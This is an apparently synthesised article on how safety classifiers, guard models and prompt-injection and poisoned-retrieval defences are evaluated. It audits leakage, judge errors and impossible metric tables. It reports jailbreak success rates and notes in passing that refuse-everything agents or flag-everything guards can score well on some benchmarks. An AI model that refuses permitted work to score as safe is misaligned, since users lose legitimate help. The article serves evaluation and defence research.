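The correction may also be too harsh on methods that produce many flagged answers to the same request, since only one of them has to be a real failure. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request. This gives more confidence that the chatbot really failed, unless all the answers were wrongly flagged for the same reason.

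### One classifier as both filter and judge

Suppose a chatbot writes 1,000 harmful answers and a classifier used as a filter blocks 900. If the same classifier then judges the remaining 100 at the same threshold, it will label all of them harmless, because it already did so when filtering. The measured attack success rate is 0%, but the true rate is 10%. The measured rate would still be 0% if the filter had blocked only 100 answers.

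Abdulkadir used one classifier as both the filter and the metric when comparing safety instructions and filters, and lists this as a limitation because the two share blind spots. Yet the measured success rates were far from zero. With no safety instructions and a filter that replaced every answer scoring 0.5 or more with a standard refusal, 90% of jailbreak prompts still counted as successful.

If the judge also used a cut-off of 0.5, those successes must have been the standard refusals. The classifier scores the prompt and the answer together, so a harmful prompt could make even a refusal look harmful. The judge may instead have used a lower cut-off. Either way, the 90% is poor evidence that attacks got past the filter.

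*Bloom* (2025), a study of a chatbot that helps people change their behaviour, has a milder version of the problem. Its filter rewrites harmful messages, and the researchers tested the rewrites with the filter's own classification prompts. A rewritten message could pass because the harm was gone or because the classifier missed it in the new wording. The classifier had F1 scores above 0.9 on original messages, so the rewriting probably removed much of the harm, but nobody had measured the classifier's recall on rewritten messages. The researchers also found that experts had wrongly labelled seven of the 100 test messages as safe.

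Using a different model as the judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured this for a panel of nine models on a general language task. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\phi$, the panel is worth about

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

independent judges. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Safety judges have the same problem. On answers that every other judge in *A Coin Flip for Safety* had got wrong, the accuracy of the remaining judge fell as low as 17%.

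## How often published results contain these faults

To estimate how common these faults are, researchers have to pick a set of papers first and then check every one, because a list of faulty results leaves out the sound ones. Several groups have done this since 2019, mostly in fields close to safety classification.

### Two audits of security research

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) checked 30 papers for ten pitfalls. The papers use machine learning to detect malware, network intrusions and other threats, and all appeared at the four leading security conferences within ten years. Two reviewers assessed each paper independently, then settled their differences in front of a third. Their initial assessments agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 (1 would be perfect agreement).

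Every paper had at least three of the ten pitfalls. In 90% of the papers, at least some of the data didn't represent the real problem well. In 73%, the model had learned from information it wouldn't have in practice, such as test data. More than half used unsuitable performance measures. The papers discussed only 22% of the pitfalls the reviewers found in them.

Arp and colleagues also asked 135 researchers who had worked on the 30 papers for their view. The 49 who replied had written 13 of the papers. All 49 agreed that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, but they named 2.77 on average, below the reviewers' minimum of three. On average they agreed with 63% of the reviewers' findings, so the number of pitfalls found depends a good deal on who decides what counts as one.

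Evertz and colleagues, whose experiment with GPT-4 snapshots appears above, did a similar audit for language models. They covered all 72 papers from eight security and software conferences in 2023 and 2024 that met their criteria. Two reviewers from a group of fifteen checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Evertz and colleagues report a mean Fleiss' kappa of 0.55, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pairs settled all but 25 of the 648 ratings without help from the larger group.

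Every paper had at least one pitfall, fully or partly present. The table shows the five pitfalls that matter most for safety classifiers, with the number of papers in each category.

| Pitfall | Present | Partly present | Likely present | Discussed in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version not identified | 53 | 9 | 0 | 0 of 62 |
| Leakage | 15 | 5 | 27 | 10 of 47 |
| Findings extended to untested models | 14 | 19 | 1 | 5 of 34 |
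| Reliance on features unrelated to the task | 4 | 1 | 17 | 2 of 22 |
| Unvalidated labels from a language model | 8 | 6 | 1 | 9 of 15 |

The first row largely explains why every paper had at least one pitfall. Leaving out the model version makes a result hard to reproduce, but it doesn't make the result wrong. This omission also lowers the share of pitfalls that the papers discussed, which was 15.7% (41 of about 260 cases). No paper discussed the 62 cases of an unidentified model, and without them the share would be about 21%.

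Fourteen of the 72 papers are about the safety of generative AI. A pitfall was fully present in 25 of their 126 ratings (19.8%), an average of fewer than two of the nine pitfalls per paper. The rate for the whole sample was similar, at 20.7%. The 19.8% excludes pitfalls that were partly or likely present. It also doesn't measure how often safety papers misname a metric or tune a threshold on the test data, because neither fault is among the nine.

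### Leakage

Evertz and colleagues found leakage fully present in 20.8% of the papers they reviewed and likely in another 37.5%. Adding the partly affected papers brings the total to 65%, although a later passage gives 57%. In a typical "likely" case, the test set was public before the tested model's developers collected their training data. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so the reviewers couldn't confirm these cases.

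One experiment suggests that such test sets don't always leak. PrimeVul is a collection of security flaws from well-known open-source projects, so it could easily have ended up in training data. Evertz and colleagues gave seven language models the first half of each of 100 commit messages (notes that programmers attach to a change) and 100 functions. No model completed any of them, even approximately. A model can learn from a text it can't recite, but the 37.5% is best read as the share of papers in which leakage is plausible.

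To measure the effect of known leakage, researchers trained a model called CodeT5+ to spot security flaws in code and added part of the test set to the training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised F1 by about 0.08 to 0.11 on three datasets, and F1 kept rising almost linearly as they added more.

The gain should be smaller for a classifier that is already good. If a model memorised the leaked fifth of the test set and did no better on the rest, its errors would fall by about a fifth:

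$$\Delta F_1 \approx 0.2 \times (1 - F_1)$$

By this rule, gains of 0.08 to 0.11 fit a starting F1 of roughly 0.45 to 0.60. A safety classifier with a true F1 of 0.90 would gain only about 0.02 from the same leak.

The largest collection of known cases comes from Kapoor and Narayanan. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gathered 20 reviews that had found leakage in fields such as radiology, genomics and satellite imaging, and counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), counted 294, even though it drew on 22 reviews. By May 2024, the running list on their website, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields.

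A stricter count appears to explain the drop from 329 to 294. The preprint included all 62 papers in a review of radiology and all 30 in the audit by Arp and colleagues, presumably because it counted papers with any pitfall in those two fields, not only leakage. The later list includes only 16 and 22 of them, which removes 54 papers. The journal version also added two neuroimaging reviews, which account for 19 affected papers in the list, bringing the total to 294 (329 − 54 + 19). Much of the later rise to 648 comes from a single review of research on law, which found leakage in 156 of 171 papers.

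These totals are not rates, because the list doesn't give the number of papers checked for 21 of the 41 reviews, and several of those reviews concern a single faulty paper. The other 20 reviews checked 1,014 papers and found leakage in 560, or 55%. Without the review covering law, the share is 48%. In individual reviews it ranges from 15% to 100%.

Even 48% may be too high for research in general, because a review that found no leakage would not be on the list. But reviewers also miss cases, since most read only the papers, not the code. Kapoor and Narayanan found leakage in four of 12 papers on predicting civil wars, and a reader could not have caught any of the four errors from the text. A reader also could not have told from Agrawal and Awekar's paper that their code copied the bullying posts before splitting the data.

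In a blog post, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that the total is a vast underestimate. They suspect that medical fields dominate the list because medical researchers check each other's work more carefully. The list has no entry for hate speech detection or content moderation, although Arango and colleagues documented two clear cases in this area in 2019.

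### Arithmetic errors and a mislabelled rate

Reviewers can check the arithmetic in a published table without the data or the code. In *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments*, Shepperd, Guo and colleagues (2019) did this for 49 papers on predicting which parts of a program contain defects. Where a paper gave enough information, they rebuilt the confusion matrix behind each result and tested whether the published numbers were consistent with it.

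Of 2,456 results, 262 (10.7%) were inconsistent, 1,479 were consistent and 715 could not be checked. The inconsistent results were 15% of those that could be checked. The share of papers with at least one inconsistent result was much higher, at 16 of 49 (33%), because some papers contain hundreds of results. Seven papers, including one of the 16, ran many significance tests without adjusting for the number of tests. In total, 22 of the 49 papers (45%) had a demonstrable error.

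Some of the errors may be typos that change nothing important. Shepperd and colleagues can't tell, because their method shows that numbers are inconsistent but not why. Their sample is also narrow, since it comes from a review of one method of defect prediction. But they looked for only two kinds of error, so the papers probably contain others.

The audits also contain errors. Shepperd and colleagues write that 22 of the 35 papers with checkable matrices have errors, but their table shows 19 of 35. The other three papers with errors are ones whose matrices they couldn't check. Evertz and colleagues report that the eight papers with unvalidated labels make up 15.3% of their sample, but 8 of 72 is 11.1%.

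A larger slip appears in a 2026 review of 210 AI safety benchmarks by Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. They estimate how often a chatbot would answer a harmful request in real use by multiplying the share of such requests it answers by how common the requests are:

| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of all requests | Printed result | Result from the formula |
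|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1.15% | 0.15% |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 0.12% | 0.90% |

Swapping the two figures in the third column makes both printed results correct, so those figures are probably in the wrong rows. The mistake doesn't undermine the point that equal refusal rates can mean very different amounts of harm. But a reader who took the table at face value would think violent answers were about ten times as common as sexual ones, whereas the listed inputs imply that sexual answers would be about six times as common as violent ones.

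Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, found a misnamed metric while comparing six defences. (The Model Context Protocol is a standard for connecting chatbots to outside tools.) An early version of one preprint listed false positive rates of 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0%, but these were the shares of benign requests that the defence let through, so higher was better. The preprint now has corrected figures, but anyone who copied the old ones without noting the version may still be repeating them.

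### Missing false positive rates and easy test sets

Only three of those six defences come with a usable false positive rate. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, found a similar gap in 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned retrieval. Many chatbots look up documents before they answer, and an attacker can plant documents containing false information. Filters try to remove these before the chatbot reads them.

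Twelve of the 21 evaluations don't report a false positive rate at the threshold the filter uses, so readers can't tell how many genuine documents it throws away. The count of twelve depends on some judgement calls, because Kumar and Sahaym's table has a plain "no" for ten evaluations and a qualified answer for three, one of which concerns a system that isn't a detector.

The planted documents in these tests are often easy to spot. In eight evaluations, they contain the user's question word for word. In five others, they have an unusual length or repeat the same passage several times. Two evaluations have neither cue, and for the remaining six, the published material doesn't show whether either cue is present. In one of the test sets, a simple word count separates planted documents from genuine ones with an AUROC of 0.999.

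Kumar and Sahaym also measured how much the copied question helps a filter by deleting the question from the documents of PoisonedRAG, a widely used attack, and changing nothing else. The retrieval system still found 93% of the documents. But for their re-implementation of RAGuard, a published filter, AUROC fell from 0.953 to 0.758 and the miss rate rose from 19% to 76%. Attackers can leave the question out, so the results without it are more relevant to a company that wants to use the filter.

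Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a similar cue when they audited their own defence, CASCADE. About two-thirds of its test records consist of a text inside one of five fixed wrappers, and the wrapper alone reveals whether the record is an attack.

CASCADE also shows how a definition can change a false positive rate. It can allow a request, block it, or refer it to a person. In one configuration, its false positive rate is 11.70% if a referral counts as a positive and 1.51% if only a block does. The lower figure would be correct for a company that only cares about wrongly blocked requests. But CASCADE referred 68.5% of all requests in the test, including attacks, so the company might need many reviewers.

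Reviews of safety benchmarks mostly count design choices, which aren't errors in themselves. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the 210 benchmarks they reviewed rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail, 81% test only risks that their developers defined in advance, and 34% state which risks they leave out. They add that benchmarks typically report pass rates without confidence intervals, so even when the rates are correct, small differences between models are hard to interpret.

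*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) catalogues 40 benchmarks and classifies 24 as measuring only safety. An agent that refused every task could presumably score well on many of those 24.

### Why the figures don't add up to one rate

Averaging these figures would be a mistake. Shepperd and colleagues' 10.7% is a share of results, their 45% is a share of papers, and Yu and colleagues' 79% is a share of benchmarks. Studies also define the faults differently. Kapoor and Narayanan count some kinds of unrepresentative test data as leakage, while Arp and colleagues treat sampling bias as a separate pitfall.

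Missing information also leaves a wide range for most faults. If an audit of $N$ papers confirms a fault in $c$ of them and can't decide about $u$ more, the share of papers in the sample with the fault is somewhere in this range:

$$\frac{c}{N} \;\le\; \text{share with the fault} \;\le\; \frac{c+u}{N}$$

Shepperd and colleagues confirmed inconsistent matrices in 16 of 49 papers and couldn't check 14, so between 33% and 61% of the papers have them. Evertz and colleagues confirmed leakage in 28% of the papers they audited, including partly affected ones, and the figure rises to 65% with likely cases. The share could be above 65%, because the reviewers had a separate label for papers that were too unclear to judge.

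A fault may also change a result only slightly, and its effect can depend on the metric. Arp and colleagues trained a malware detector called DREBIN on harmless apps from Google Play and malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Google Play's web address became one of the strongest signs of a harmless app. When the malicious apps came from Google Play too, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, but accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. An audit would count one biased dataset whichever metric was reported, but a reader who saw only the accuracy would hardly notice the problem.

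Most of the audited papers are from neighbouring fields, and safety classifier papers could contain faults more or less often. For example, defect prediction papers don't usually need a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, so they avoid the judge errors described in the previous section. These faults are probably common enough to check for in every paper, but the audits don't support a statement such as "45% of safety classifier papers contain errors".

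### What an audit of safety classifier papers would need

Nobody appears to have published an audit of safety classifier papers alone. The 14 papers on generative AI safety are the closest available sample, but that category is broader than classifiers and the sample is very small. If a fault affected about 20% of 14 randomly chosen papers, the 95% margin of error would be roughly 21 percentage points either way, compared with about 5.5 points for 200 papers. A fault that affects 2% of all papers would be absent from a sample of 14 about 75% of the time, and from a sample of 200 only about 2% of the time.

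Small samples have misled researchers in this area. In their audit of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues compared how well models recognised safe records in R-Judge with how safely they behaved in another benchmark, AgentHarm. The rank correlation was −0.64 among seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but +0.02 among 18 models.

The auditors would first need to list all papers from a fixed period that introduce or compare a safety classifier, and then draw a random sample from that list. A sample of well-known or suspicious papers would have the same problem as lists of known cases. The sample should include hate speech detectors, guard models, prompt-attack detectors, probes and judges in known proportions, since their typical faults probably differ. It should also include company reports, because buyers rely on them too.

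Two people would code each paper independently, using definitions fixed in advance. A possible coding scheme is:

| Fault | What the coders would record | Where they would look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or misnamed metric | Whether the numbers fit together, and which formula gives the printed value | Tables, code |
| Uninformative score | The base rate, and the score of a rule that flags everything | Tables, dataset description |
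| Threshold or model chosen on test data | Which data each choice used, and how many options the researchers tried | Text, code |
| Leakage | Duplicates, shared authors or sources, and any processing before the split | Data, code |
| Unfair baseline | Test items, harm policy, model version, tuning, and false positive rate for each classifier | Text, code |
| Unreliable answer key | Who made the labels, and the judge's recall and false positive rate against human labels | Text, labelled data |

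For each fault, the coders would choose between "present", "absent", "can't tell" and "doesn't apply". "Can't tell" must be a separate option, because otherwise a paper that reports very little would seem to have fewer faults than one that reports everything. The audit should publish the coders' agreement for each fault, since some are much easier to judge than others. Two people will nearly always agree on whether a precision figure fits its confusion matrix, but they may well disagree about whether a baseline had enough tuning.

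To find out how much the faults matter, the auditors would also have to correct them and rerun the experiments, as Arango and colleagues did for hate speech. That would be impractical for all 200 papers but feasible for a random subset of those with public code and data. The results would apply only to papers that share their code and data, since the others might have more faults or fewer.

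## Checking a published table by arithmetic

A reader needs only the published table to check for the first fault in that coding scheme, numbers that are inconsistent with each other. Most scores in a table are calculated from the same four counts, so some combinations of scores are impossible.

### A small impossible table

Suppose a paper tests a classifier on 100 harmful and 100 benign messages, and reports a recall of 0.90, a precision of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.91. The recall means 90 true positives, because 89 would give 0.89 and 91 would give 0.91. With 90 true positives, precision rounds to 0.95 only if there are 5 false positives (4 would give 0.96 and 6 would give 0.94). The classifier therefore got 90 harmful and 95 benign messages right, which is an accuracy of 185 / 200, or 0.925. The paper reports 0.91, so its figures cannot all be correct.

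The calculation doesn't show which number is wrong, because changing either the precision to 0.92 or the recall to 0.87 would make the table consistent. The error may instead be in the description of the test set, since all three scores are possible with 122 harmful and 78 benign messages.

A reader can quickly check that F1 lies between precision and recall. Accuracy must lie between recall and the share of benign items that the classifier passes, because it is a weighted average of the two. A percentage of a small group must also correspond to a whole number of members, so 17% of ten people is impossible. Shepperd and colleagues recount that Brown and Heathers used this last rule on psychology papers and found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 articles they could test.

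### DConfusion and mlscorecheck

Bowes, Hall and Gray (2012), in *Comparing the performance of fault prediction models which report multiple performance measures*, worked backwards from scores to counts so that they could compare 601 models for predicting software faults, from 42 studies that used different metrics. The base rate, recall and precision are enough to rebuild all four cells of the confusion matrix, as shares of all items. If a paper doesn't give the base rate, readers can calculate it from accuracy, recall and precision, using the formula applied earlier to the platforms' transparency reports. For the impossible table, that formula gives 61% harmful messages instead of 50%. The method usually needs three suitable figures. AUROC isn't suitable because it summarises many thresholds, each with its own confusion matrix.

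Shepperd and colleagues used the technique in their audit under the name that Bowes, Hall and Gray gave it in *DConfusion*. To avoid false alarms from rounding, they allowed recomputed scores to differ from the printed ones by up to 0.05, and base rates by up to 0.1. In the impossible table, the accuracy is off by only 0.015 and would pass, but the base rate is off by 0.11 and would narrowly fail.

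The 2012 paper also contains errors. It gives two formulas for calculating the base rate from the same three quantities. In its own example, where the base rate is 33.3%, one formula gives 33.3% and the other gives 32.1%.

The Python package introduced in *mlscorecheck* (Kovács and Fazekas, 2023) treats rounding exactly. It requires as input the reported scores, the uncertainty from rounding, and a description of the test. *Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2024) explains the method. For every possible number of true positives, the program calculates which numbers of true negatives each score allows. If no pair of whole numbers satisfies all the scores, the table is impossible. In the worked example, with 90 true positives, the stated precision requires 95 true negatives, while the accuracy requires between 91 and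 93.

For a single confusion matrix, the package covers 20 scores, including accuracy, recall, precision, F1 and balanced accuracy. Bowes and colleagues define "G-mean" from recall and precision, whereas Fazekas and Kovács define the geometric mean from recall and the share of negatives the classifier passes. A checker that used the wrong one of these formulas would reject a correct table.

The test is much stronger when scores are reported to more decimal places. In one of Fazekas and Kovács' examples, with 1,000 positive and 6,000 negative items, only two of about six million possible confusion matrices match three scores given to four decimals. If the accuracy is changed from 0.6801 to 0.6811, no matrix matches.

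When values are printed to two decimals, the assumed uncertainty can decide the outcome of the check. Ordinary rounding puts the true value within 0.005 of the printed one, but the package defaults to a margin of 0.01 in case the authors cut off digits instead. At that margin, 89 true positives and 5 false positives just fit the worked example, so the program would find no contradiction. A reader who is confident that the authors rounded normally should enter 0.005.

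Fazekas and Kovács say that their test never raises a false alarm, but this is true only if the user has described the experiment correctly and the tested paper uses the standard definitions. Their 2023 preprint, *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, gives the example of a highly cited paper on skin lesions whose scores failed the test. Each score in that paper was an average over both classes, weighted by class size, which makes recall identical to accuracy. The arithmetic may have been correct, but readers would have misunderstood the scores.

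A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. According to the mlscorecheck package's documentation (*Binary classification*), scores that pass may still come from a non-standard calculation.

### Averages over folds

Papers that use cross-validation usually calculate each score on every fold and print the average. Each fold has its own confusion matrix, so the averaged scores may not match any single matrix. One of the matrices that Bowes and colleagues rebuilt had a negative share of true negatives, which they attributed partly to averaging and rounding.

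Trying every combination is hopeless even for small data. Five folds with ten positive and ten negative items each allow roughly ten billion combinations. The package uses integer linear programming instead, a method for finding whole numbers that satisfy a set of linear conditions. Average recall over $k$ folds is linear in the true positives, because the number of positive items $P_i$ in each fold is fixed:

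$$\bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{TP_i}{P_i}$$

Precision has true positives in both its numerator and its denominator, so it isn't linear in the counts, and neither is F1. For fold averages, the package can therefore test only accuracy, recall, the share of negatives passed, and balanced accuracy. If the scores were calculated from counts summed over all folds, the ordinary test for one matrix applies.

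The test also requires the number of positive and negative items in each fold, which papers often leave out. For small datasets, the program can try every possible set of counts, of which there are 673 for 30 positive and 300 negative items in five folds.

This kind of check revealed leakage in a paper on predicting premature births. On a dataset of 38 positive and 262 negative records, the paper reported an average accuracy of 94.47% and a recall of 91.39%, with 97.33% of negatives correctly classified. Fazekas and Kovács found these scores impossible under all 918 ways of dividing the records into five folds. The paper's authors had created artificial positive records to bring the number of positives to 244, but hadn't said whether they also tested on them. With 244 positives, the scores are possible. Other researchers had already reimplemented the method and concluded that the artificial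 records were probably added before the split, much as Agrawal and Awekar had copied bullying posts before splitting their data.

A reader could have suspected this with one line of arithmetic. Since accuracy is a weighted average, the implied share of positive records is about

$$\pi \approx \frac{97.33 - 94.47}{97.33 - 91.39} = 48\%$$

The real data have 13% positives, and the enlarged data have 48%. (The result is approximate because the scores are averages over folds.)

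The same calculation detects the copied posts in Arango and colleagues' rerun of Agrawal and Awekar's code. The accuracy of 94.4% and the recall for each class imply that about 45% of the test tweets were harmless. In the original data, 68% of tweets were harmless, and tripling the hateful tweets would lower that share to about 41%.

### "Micro" averages that differ

Arango and colleagues' replication also contains a mislabelled metric. For the first classifier, with the leakage removed, they report a "micro" average precision of 82.3, recall of 82.1 and F1 of 80.7. The F1 is lower than both the precision and the recall, which is impossible if all three are calculated from the same set of counts.

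A micro average adds up the counts for all classes before calculating the score. Every tweet in this test has one correct label and gets one predicted label. If the classifier calls a racist tweet sexist, that is one false positive for "sexist" and one false negative for "racist". The two totals are therefore always equal, and

$$\text{micro precision} = \text{micro recall} = \text{micro F1} = \text{accuracy}$$

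The printed values are close to averages of the class scores weighted by class size. The replication's results on the SemEval tweets allow a more exact comparison, because the paper gives the class sizes (5,217 non-hateful and 3,783 hateful tweets).

| Test and classifier | Printed "micro" precision, recall, F1 | Weighted by class size | Actual micro average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tweets, first classifier | 82.3, 82.1, 80.7 | 82.2, 81.6, 80.5 | 82.1 |
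| SemEval, first classifier | 63.8, 60.8, 51.6 | 63.9, 60.8, 51.7 | 60.8 |
| SemEval, second classifier | 59.6, 59.7, 59.7 | 59.6, 59.7, 51.3 | 59.7 |

(The first row uses class shares rounded to whole percentages, which probably explains its larger differences. The last column is the printed recall, since recall weighted by class size is the same as accuracy.)

A second problem with the last row is that its F1 of 59.7 matches the actual micro average, while the 51.7 above it is a weighted average. A reader comparing the two SemEval rows would think the second classifier was eight points better, but the first is slightly ahead on both averages, by 51.7 to 51.3 (weighted) and 60.8 to 59.7 (micro).

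None of this affects the main findings of the replication, which depend on the scores for each class and their macro averages. The macro-F1 of 73.1 correctly equals the mean of the three printed class scores.

### The 57.2-point gap

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,445 prompts. Most came from public datasets, but 145 were new, to see whether the guards could handle prompts they couldn't have trained on. The discussion gives Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy as 85.3% on the full test set and 33.8% on the new prompts, and reports the gap as 57.2 points, but the difference between those two figures is 51.5 points.

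The reported gap of 57.2 points is correct. A results table gives Qwen3Guard's accuracy on the public prompts alone as 91.0%, which is 57.2 points above its 33.8% on the new prompts. The abstract pairs these two figures correctly, but the discussion gives the overall accuracy where it should give the public accuracy. Changing the gap to 51.5 to match the discussion would introduce an error, because the overall figure already includes the new prompts.

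The benign prompts listed in Young's table of sources add up to 610, but the table gives their total as 510. The results for a community version of LlamaGuard show that 510 is correct. The model passed 99.4% of benign prompts and caught 4.5% of the 935 harmful ones. Its accuracy would therefore be 42.0% with 610 benign prompts and 38.0% with 510, and Young reports 38.0%.

The public prompts must then be 800 harmful and 500 benign, while the new prompts are 135 harmful and 10 benign. A guard that lets nearly everything through would do much better on the public prompts because a larger share of them is benign. The published gap mixes this effect with any real difference in catching attacks.

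The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts and separate the two. Qwen3Guard got 1,183 public and 49 new prompts right, and 465 of all its correct answers were on benign prompts. The only unknown is how many of the ten new benign prompts it passed. If that number is $b$, then

$$\text{recall on public attacks} = \frac{718 + b}{800}, \qquad \text{recall on new attacks} = \frac{49 - b}{135}$$

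Letting $b$ run from 0 to 10 gives the range for each guard:

| Guard | Published gap in accuracy | Recall on public attacks | Recall on new attacks | Gap in recall, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% | 53.5 to 62.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% | 0.4 to 9.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% | −5.7 to 3.0 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 9.9 | 58–59% | 47–55% | 3.3 to 12.0 |
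| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% | −4.0 to 4.7 |

Qwen3Guard's gap is real, but LlamaGuard-3-8B's gap of 26.2 points almost disappears. LlamaGuard-3-8B misses most of both the public and the new attacks, and it may even have caught a larger share of the new ones.

Young proposes ranking guards mainly by how little their accuracy drops from public prompts to new ones, and suggests Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B or LlamaGuard-3-1B for settings where new attacks are likely. Both caught more of the new attacks than Qwen3Guard, but they also misclassified more than a third of benign prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard. A program that flagged everything would be 61.5% accurate on the public prompts and 93.1% accurate on the new ones, so it would easily rank first by this measure.

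WildGuard's published accuracy on the 145 new prompts is 41.5%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 145 gives that figure, since 60 gives 41.4% and 61 gives 42.1%. WildGuard's results probably leave out the ten new benign prompts. That would make this accuracy 56 of 135, and it would fit all of WildGuard's other published accuracies too.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught 49.9% of harmful prompts, but Young reports in the text that it allowed only 12.5%. The remaining 37.6% are presumably outputs that Young's software couldn't read as a verdict, which count as wrong but not as "allowed". A company would need to know about these outputs, because the guard's real recall depends on whether the company's system blocks prompts that get no clear verdict.

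### Faults that leave a consistent table

The premature-birth paper failed the test because its leak changed the number of positive records. Most leaks leave that number unchanged. For example, Badjatiya and colleagues trained word vectors on the test tweets, but this didn't change the number of tweets in each class. When Arango and colleagues reran that code, the three micro averages were all 94.6 and the macro-F1 of 93.1 was the mean of the class scores. The table passes every check in this section, although the macro-F1 is 20 points too high.

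A threshold chosen on the test data is just as hard to detect by arithmetic. Neves and colleagues got an F1 of 0.92 with their best threshold, and that score came from a real confusion matrix. Readers can learn how many thresholds the researchers tried before choosing one only from the text or the code.

Arithmetic also can't show whether the prompts were labelled sensibly. Ten of Young's new prompts are "boundary cases", and the guards allowed them in 87.8% of verdicts, which Young counts as misses. That percentage is 79 of 90, so it must cover nine guards instead of ten. Young must also have labelled at least nine of the ten prompts harmful, because nine guards could miss eight harmful prompts at most 72 times. The three examples given are a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed, a locksmith's apprentice asking how lockpicking works, and a student asking about the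 symptoms of common poisons. Many people would want a chatbot to answer all three, but a guard that allowed them would be marked wrong on at least two.

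## Checks before a deployment decision

People who have to act on a classifier result often have only the document published by the classifier's developer to rely on. A company may use it to choose a guard model or a threshold, and an AI developer needs the same kind of figures to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Readers can use arithmetic to find impossible numbers, but to find other faults they need to know how the classifier's developer ran the test.

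### What three laboratory documents disclose

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable guard models that apply whatever policy the operator supplies. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announces a retrained classifier for the chatbot Claude Fable 5. When this classifier fires, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts how often the chatbot GPT-5.6 Sol will break OpenAI's content rules, as judged by an automated labeller.

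| | gpt-oss-safeguard | Fable 5 biology classifier | GPT-5.6 Sol forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example of a result | F1 of 79.3% on ToxicChat | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns |
| Confusion matrix | No | No | No |
| Origin of the threshold | No | No | No |
| Base rate | No | No | Yes, according to the labeller |
| Version tested | Both models named | "Launch" and "update", without version numbers | Model named |
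| Uncertainty | One remark on significance | No | Significance test |

(The middle column covers the announcement's main text, and the last column covers only the forecast.)

At ToxicChat's base rate of about 7%, a guard that catches 70% of toxic prompts and flags 0.5% of non-toxic prompts has an F1 of 79.3%. So does a guard that catches 95% and flags 3.4%. A buyer can't tell from gpt-oss-safeguard's F1 which of these two guards it resembles more.

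OpenAI's other main measure, "multi-policy accuracy", is even harder to use because it depends on the number of policies, which OpenAI doesn't give. It counts an answer as right only if it matches the labels for every policy at once, and the larger model scores 46.3%. If a model is right with probability $a$ on each of $k$ policies, and its errors are independent, it scores $a^k$. A score of 46.3% would then mean 86% accuracy per policy with five policies and 96% with twenty.

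The 85% reduction in Anthropic's announcement covers all fallbacks, both correct and incorrect. If traffic stayed the same and the update lost no correct blocks, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks must have been on requests that Anthropic no longer wants to block. That is plausible, because Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. But a drop in recall would also reduce fallbacks. Anthropic verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but did not say how often.

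Anthropic said at the launch that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. The Hacker News (2026) points out that this figure includes correct blocks, so it isn't a false positive rate. It is also an average over all users, and a hospital's staff would presumably have seen far more fallbacks than a team of programmers.

OpenAI, by contrast, presents more blocking as progress. Its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. Better recall could explain the whole increase only if the earlier safeguards caught at most a tenth of such activity. Otherwise, some of the increase must come from more false alarms, a broader definition of what to block, or a change in what users do. An 85% fall or a tenfold rise in blocking can be an improvement, but readers need recall and a false positive rate to confirm it.

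The forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol is the most informative of the three about real traffic. OpenAI took past conversations, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and labelled the results automatically. At 8.6 violations per 100,000 turns, even a tiny false positive rate matters, because a labeller that wrongly flagged one harmless turn in 10,000 would report ten violations per 100,000 even if there were none. OpenAI warns that the labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour, and mainly uses them to compare GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor.

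Two changes were significant in that comparison. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and disallowed mental health responses fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Detecting the rise at OpenAI's 10% significance level would take roughly 80,000 turns from each model. OpenAI did not correct for the number of tests, so with ten categories, up to one change would be expected to look significant by chance.

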